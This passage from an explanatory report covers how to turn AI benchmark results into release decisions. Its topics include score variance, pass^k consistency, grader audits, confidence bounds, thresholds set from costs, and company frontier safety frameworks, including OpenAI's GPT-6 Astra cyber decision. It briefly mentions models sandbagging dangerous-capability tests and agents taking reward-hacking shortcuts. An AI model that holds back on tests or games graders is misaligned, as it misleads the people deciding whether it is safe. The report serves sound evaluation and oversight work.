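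The best agent in the study solved only about 64% of the tasks, and the leading models of late 2026 probably vary less between runs on this benchmark. If an agent passes 97% of 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of its score between runs can't exceed 0.8 points. It could be much larger on harder and smaller benchmarks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.68, even though the testers reset the software before every run.

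### Average success and consistency

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent try has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. But an agent that always succeeds at four-fifths of its tasks and never at the rest also averages 80%. The second agent would be much easier to use, because users could learn which tasks to do themselves.

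Repeated runs can tell these cases apart. Bjarnason and colleagues report the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k tries, known as pass@k, and the share it solves every time, known as pass^k:

| Agent | One try | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

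If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5% chance of solving every task, it would solve only about 10% of them in all five attempts. It actually solved 49.1% in all five, so most of its successes were on tasks it could do reliably. The last column is the relevant one for a company whose agent does the same job every day without supervision.

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, measured the reliability of agents more broadly. By this they mean how dependably an agent works, not how repeatable its score is. They use 12 measures in four groups:

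- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same results, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules and how much harm that does.

One of the consistency measures is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 for an agent that either always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0.36 for one with an 80% chance of success on every task. The overall reliability score excludes safety, which is reported separately.

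The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, even though the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and almost not at all on GAIA, which tests general assistants. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

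The study is limited in ways that matter for a release decision. It used one harness per benchmark and only 26 τ-bench tasks, because many tasks in that benchmark had errors. Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a 50% success rate should score 0 on the consistency measure but averages 0.2 with five runs. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how consistent the models of late 2026 are.

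A newer study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on much simpler tasks. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

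Those figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. Also, 73% of the mistakes were in visual perception, so a company whose agent reads only text might see fewer. The gap between the two kinds of score still shows that a 97% average is weak evidence of consistency.

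On long professional tasks, results are much less stable. Sediqin and colleagues ran 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of five agents. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial success and failure.

How much consistency a product needs depends on who checks its work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The person can catch some of the failures, but may stop looking closely after seeing nine good results in a row.

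### An invented release decision

Suppose a company will release an office agent only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the agent completes at least 75% of a certain kind of task. It tests the agent on 400 randomly chosen tasks, and the grader passes 328 of them, or 82%. The standard error is 1.9 points. The company is only worried that the true rate might be too low, so it uses a one-sided lower bound, which is the score minus 1.645 standard errors. This gives 79%, well above the 75% threshold.

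The company then audits the grader. Reviewers check 100 of the 328 passes at random and find that 8 are false. They also check all 72 failures and find that 9 were correct. The corrected score is

0.82 × 0.92 + 9/400 = 0.777, or 77.7%

This is still above 75%, but it is less certain than the original score, because the reviewers checked only some of the passes. If the true share of false passes is 12% instead of 8%, the score falls to about 74%. The squared standard error therefore has two parts:

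SE² = s(1 − s)/n + P² × a(1 − a) × (1/m − 1/N)

Here s is the corrected score (0.777), n is the number of tasks (400), P is the share of tasks that the grader passed (0.82), a is the share of audited passes that were false (0.08), m is the number of passes audited (100) and N is the total number of passes (328). The first term accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and the second for uncertainty from the passes that nobody checked. The failures add nothing to the second term because the reviewers checked them all. The standard error is 2.8 points and the lower bound is about 73%, so the company hasn't shown that the agent meets the threshold.

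| Evidence | Score | Lower bound | Bar of 75% met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, no audit | 82% | 79% | Only if the grader makes no mistakes |
| 400 tasks, 100 passes and all failures audited | 77.7% | 73% | Not shown |
| 400 tasks, everything audited, same error rates | 77.7% | 74.3% | Not shown |
| 1,000 tasks, everything audited, same rates | 77.7% | 75.5% | Yes |

Auditing the remaining 228 passes would help but probably wouldn't be enough, so the company also needs more tasks. If the agent's true pass rate is 77.7%, its score on a new test will still vary by chance, so a fully audited test of 1,000 tasks has only about a two in three chance of meeting the requirement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,500 tasks.

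When an AI model does the grading, evaluators can measure its error rates on a small set of answers that people have also graded, then use those rates to correct its scores on a much larger set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the errors can push a score in either direction. If an AI judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a system that is right half the time will score 60%, which is too high, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 84%, which is too low.

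The small set of human-graded answers limits how precise the result can be. For the same judge and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that people would have to grade about 200 answers to get the interval below 10 points wide, even if the judge graded an unlimited number. If the judge is not accurate enough, a test that uses only the human grades may be better, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out how accurate the judge must be for its grades to improve on that test.

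### Setting the threshold from costs

The 75% bar in the invented case could come from what successes and failures are worth. Suppose each completed task saves the company $10 and each failure costs it $30 to put right. If G is the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure, the agent breaks even at a success rate of

L / (G + L) = 30/40 = 75%

The company also has to decide how sure it must be that the agent meets the bar. Feng and colleagues distinguish two errors, certifying a system that fails too often and rejecting one that is good enough. If wrongly releasing the agent costs R and wrongly withholding it costs W, release is the better choice when the probability that the agent meets the bar is above

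R / (R + W)

A 95% requirement therefore makes sense if a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay. If it is only four times as bad, an 80% requirement is enough. In the invented case, the audited result gives a probability of about 83% that the agent meets the bar, assuming the company knew nothing about the agent beforehand. That would justify a release under the 80% requirement but not under the 95% one.

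This rule treats every wrongful release as equally bad, but an agent just below the threshold may do little damage. The company would lose 80 cents per task at a true success rate of 73% and gain about $1.08 at 77.7%. If those are the only costs and the company can withdraw the agent at any time, a limited release may be reasonable even though the agent hasn't met the 95% standard. A strict standard is easier to justify when failures hurt people outside the company or when the developer can't reverse the release, as with published weights.

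To claim that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to compare the upper confidence bound on its score with the threshold. Suppose a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model completes 12 out of 100. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 18%, just below the threshold. But this bound accounts only for chance, and the model might have completed more tasks with a better harness.

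Some requirements need their own thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to full use, with higher minimums for agents that act without human approval. For example, a company could require an agent to complete 75% of tasks on average, succeed on all five attempts at 60% of them, and commit no serious violations in 300 attempts. An agent that met the last requirement could still have a true violation rate of 1%.

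### Why to fix the threshold before testing

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system meets. In the invented case, a manager who wanted to release the agent could argue that 73% had been good enough all along. Writing down the costs before the test makes that harder, because the manager would have to explain which costs had changed.

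Developers can also get a misleading result by repeating the test, even if the threshold stays fixed. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. An agent whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Adding tasks until the lower confidence bound exceeds the threshold also raises the chance of passing by luck.

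The company can prevent most of this by writing a test plan before the first run. The plan should state the threshold, the required confidence, the number of tasks and runs, how many answers reviewers will audit, and how to handle crashed runs and faulty tasks.

The plan should also cover inconclusive results. The company in the invented case could have agreed to run one larger test on new tasks if the estimate was above 75% but the lower bound was not, and to base the decision on that test alone. Until then, its staff could use the agent on work that someone checks. If the company finds a good reason to change the plan after testing has begun, such as a broken grader, it should report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

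## Combining the evidence into a release decision

A benchmark result can settle a release decision by itself if the tasks are a fair sample of the intended work, reviewers have audited the grading, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. The online shop's test of 200 old bugs could meet these conditions, since its engineers will review every patch the agent writes. Some results can settle the decision in only one direction. If an agent fails half of a company's simplest tasks in a fair test, the company can reject the agent without further study. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without cheating, it has that ability, regardless of its other scores.

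Most other results should only prompt further testing. A high score on virology questions is a reason to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The novice biology trial tried to answer that question. No benchmark can settle whether the benefits of a release are worth its risks, or how much risk a developer may impose on people who never agreed to it.

Three common decisions each need at least the following evidence, and high stakes may call for more:

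| Decision | Minimum evidence | Finding that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two models | Both models' results on each of the same representative tasks, with the same grading and budget, and an audit of the tasks where they differ | The lead disappears after the audit or in another reasonable harness, or the leading model causes more severe failures |
| Releasing a product that must work well enough | A test of the final product on a random sample of its intended work, audited grading, a lower confidence bound above a threshold set in advance, and a limited trial with real users | The lower bound is below the threshold, or the product causes a severe failure that nobody could catch or reverse |
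| Clearing a model of a dangerous capability | Tests with safeguards off and the strongest credible elicitation, audited failures, checks for sandbagging, an upper bound well below the threshold, and expert agreement that anyone who could cause the harm could do the tasks | A success at the dangerous task, a score near the threshold that is still rising with the budget, or signs that the model is holding back |

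### Choosing between two models

An audit can make a statistically significant lead inconclusive. In the earlier comparison on 500 tasks, agent A passed 30 tasks that B failed, and B passed 15 that A failed. A's lead was three points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6. If engineers examined those 45 passing patches and found that 12 of A's and two of B's were wrong, A's lead would fall to one point, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.2, and the test would no longer show which agent is better. The engineers should also check some tasks that both agents passed, because one of the two patches may be wrong.

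If neither agent clearly leads, the shop can take the cheaper one or the one whose failures do less damage. A wrong choice between two similar agents does little harm. But the better agent may still not be good enough to use. If A fixes 45% of the shop's bugs and B fixes 35%, A may still waste more of the engineers' time than it saves.

### Releasing a product that must work well enough

The shop wanted engineers to accept at least 70% of the agent's patches. If they accept 150 of 200, the score is 75%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is just under 70%. If they accept 151, the lower bound is above 70%.

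The shop's engineers will review every patch, so a wrong decision would mostly waste their time. The shop could reasonably have required 80% confidence if it had chosen that requirement before the test, and the agent would have passed comfortably. A company that sold the same agent to customers who merge patches without review would need the larger test.

Public benchmarks mainly help the shop decide which agents to try. The trial with real users covers what the shop's own test left out, such as vague bug reports and how long reviews take. The shop should write down beforehand what would end the trial, perhaps an acceptance rate below 60% in any month or a single patch that exposes customers' data.

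### Clearing a model of a dangerous capability

When the evidence about a dangerous capability is inconclusive, the developer should act as if the model has it. The opposite rule would reward weak testing, since a model would score low and be released quickly if its developer barely tried to draw out the capability.

The developer also needs a margin for capability that its tests failed to draw out. In the earlier example of a model that completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, the upper bound of 18% was just below the 20% threshold. If better harnesses have added up to ten points for similar models, the developer should use an upper bound nearer 28%, and it can't clear the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that caution is needed because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the developer put into testing for it. If a model might be sandbagging,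 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the developer the option of finding a way of testing that overcomes it or using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

A developer that can't clear a model may still be able to release it, if it can show that its safeguards work.

### Thresholds and judgement in company frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a framework that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In all three, people weigh the test results together with other evidence, and no single score decides the matter.

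OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves AI. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests on each covered model and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds", which it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers. An internal Safety Advisory Group then uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

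OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet if the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can therefore clear a model almost entirely on the basis of low scores, which are weakest as evidence that a capability is absent. This is reasonable only if the thresholds are so low that a dangerous model would almost certainly exceed them, so a reviewer should ask how OpenAI chose them.

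Google sets "alert thresholds" below the level it considers dangerous, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The thresholds are meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If models improve too fast for this margin, or "safety buffer", Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response.

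That response can include moving the alert threshold, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sometimes right, because a test can turn out to be easier than the threat it represents. But it also resembles the manager who relaxes the standard after seeing the result, so Google should record what it learned about the test that justified the change. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

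Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies even less on fixed scores. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments for safety instead. Its higher biology threshold, for example, concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Results from a set of exam questions can inform that judgement but are hardly enough to settle it. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, so anyone comparing its biology judgements from before and after that date has to check which definition applied.

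Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is that Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

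No benchmark measures this directly, because it concerns the pace of research across a whole company. The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before a test detects the change. In November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold based on expected rather than observed performance. A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score, but a rule that required observation would take effect only after progress had sped up.

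Months earlier, it had become difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's change log in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but that confident answers now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is sensible when a test no longer gives a clear answer, because the safety work can go ahead without one.

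The same log shows how hard it is to put a number on a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for models' further growth. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best.

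### How OpenAI decided about Astra

In its release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acted on test results before they were conclusive. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

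OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, more tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

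The capability test results weighed against releasing Astra, so the case for release depended on its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave outsiders no standard for judging those safeguards. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI had written only that it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was rewriting the framework and had paused its largest planned RL training run. A reviewer would need to know what standard OpenAI applied to Astra's safeguards, when it adopted that standard, and how well the safeguards withstood skilled attackers.

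OpenAI has since added more checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

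### European and American requirements

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to make their model evaluations internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity concerns the test itself rather than real use, and a faulty grader or a large number of refusals can undermine it. A result is reproducible if other evaluators can repeat the test and get similar results.

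Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee the others. The Berkeley program's perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, was presumably reproducible but meaningless. Someone reviewing an evaluation under the Code should therefore ask for separate evidence on each requirement.

The American guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, is voluntary. It covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, and NIST published it as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments open until March 31. A developer that cites the draft is describing its own good practice, and has not passed an official test. NIST also warns that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it plans further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Buyers can still use the draft to decide what to ask a developer, since NIST wrote it partly for people who read evaluation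 reports.

### Outside audits and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full description of a safeguard can help people get around it, and the questions in a biological weapons test may be dangerous to publish. Test records can also reveal trade secrets. But if a developer withholds the evidence from everyone, outsiders can't tell whether it left something out because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

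Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors see the private evidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts. They want auditors to examine the whole company and not just its models, because harm can also come from a model that the company uses only internally, or from poor security. They describe four levels of assurance:

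- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for the most capable systems.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. They consider it a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

An audit at today's best level therefore can't rule out that a company has misled its auditors. Auditors who depend on a developer for their income also have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and working for a developer.

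Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier model developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal work that companies should use "where appropriate". It points out that few organisations can do outside assessments securely, that no technical standards exist for them, and that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Outsiders cannot reproduce some results unless developers share confidential technology.

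These are reasons to choose carefully who the outside checkers are and what they check, but they don't justify having no outside check on a decision that could harm the public. The Frontier Model Forum itself suggests a practical compromise in which assessors repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An auditor could do this for a few dozen tasks on the developer's own servers, seeing the confidential material without taking any of it away.

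Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, marks each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. Its policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the redactions would keep a reader from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of the report and the redactions as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

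Outside reviewers may finish after Anthropic has acted, because they get the report up to a week after its board does and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. The reports also don't coincide with releases, although Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. An outside review is most useful to someone approving a model's release if it covers that model and arrives before the decision.

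### What a report should contain

Most published benchmark results come with too little information for others to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

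Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the researchers' software didn't read, so the 96.5% could overstate how much developers leave out. The disagreements between repeated measurements are harder to dismiss, and if about half of those measurements differ noticeably, a reader should be wary of a score that nobody has repeated.

Reuel and colleagues also show how much a benchmark's name can conceal. A report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH turns out to concern accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500. Their framework covers the whole life of an evaluation, from its goals and any plan registered in advance to its later maintenance. OpenAI has a shorter list for outside evaluations of its models, which covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. A person making a release decision also needs the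 grading audit, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the result stops applying:

| Part of the report | What the reader should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement the test was meant to support, and the decision that depends on it |
| Tasks | The benchmark's version, subset and metric, with sample tasks or a clear description |
| System | The model version, reasoning setting, harness, tools and safeguards |
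| Budget and elicitation | Tokens, attempts, time and cost, and whether the score was still rising |
| Grading | How many passes and failures people audited, and how many errors they found |
| Validity checks | The number of refusals, contaminated answers and shortcuts, and how each changed the score |
| Uncertainty | The interval, the number of runs, and the threshold with the date on which someone fixed it |
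| Expiry | The changes that would require a new test |

The row on validity checks needs numbers, because "We checked for reward hacking" could mean that one person skimmed ten runs. It is more useful to report that two reviewers read 100 of the 400 successful runs, found shortcuts in six, and counted those six as failures. At that rate, roughly 18 of the other 300 successes probably used shortcuts too, and the score should reflect that.

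A developer that can't publish one of these items for security reasons can give it to an auditor and name the auditor in the report. A decision-maker who can't get an item either way should treat it as unknown. When the claim is that a model is safe, an unknown harness or budget is usually enough reason to withhold approval.

### When a result expires

An evaluation describes a system at one time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The same rule would work for benchmark results:

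| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat part of the test, and all of it if the results differ noticeably |
| Better harness or larger budget | Repeat any test that supported an inability claim |
| Changed safeguards | Repeat the attacks on the safeguards; results with safeguards off still hold |
| New users or a new use | Compare the tasks with the new use before relying on the score |
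| Changed or repaired benchmark | Run the old and new systems on the same version |
| Saturation, when most leading systems score near the top | Move to harder tasks for comparisons |

A low score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because someone may find a better way to use it. A dangerous ability that testers have demonstrated doesn't go away when harnesses improve. Developers therefore need to keep reviewing models they have cleared, including old ones that are still available.

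Developers can't repeat every test after every small update, so they need a rule for which updates require a new assessment. Google does a new full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for such changes partly with general benchmarks, which suit this purpose because a score only has to show that something has changed. But a general benchmark could miss an improvement in one narrow, dangerous skill, so Google may also rerun short versions of its tests for specific threats.

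OpenAI also requires a new review when the conditions of a release change significantly, such as when it lets users fine-tune a model or publishes the weights. Even if the model is identical, people can then do things with it that the earlier tests didn't cover. Smaller or compressed copies of a model that OpenAI has already cleared don't ordinarily need extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the original judgement carries over to the copies.

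Benchmarks can become outdated quickly. A developer with a 50% threshold on SWE-bench Pro would have had to replace both the test and the threshold within the year, because scores rose fast and OpenAI then found many broken tasks. The old scores may still show that a model has basic competence, but they are a poor basis for choosing between leading models.

The shop's claim applies only to version 3 of the agent, for six months, and only while every patch is reviewed. If the vendor replaces version 3 in the second month, the shop should test the new version before relying on it. Repeating the test on 50 of the 200 bugs would reveal a large drop in quality, but it would probably miss a drop of five points, because a score of 75% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about six points. The shop should therefore also track how many patches its engineers reject in the following weeks.
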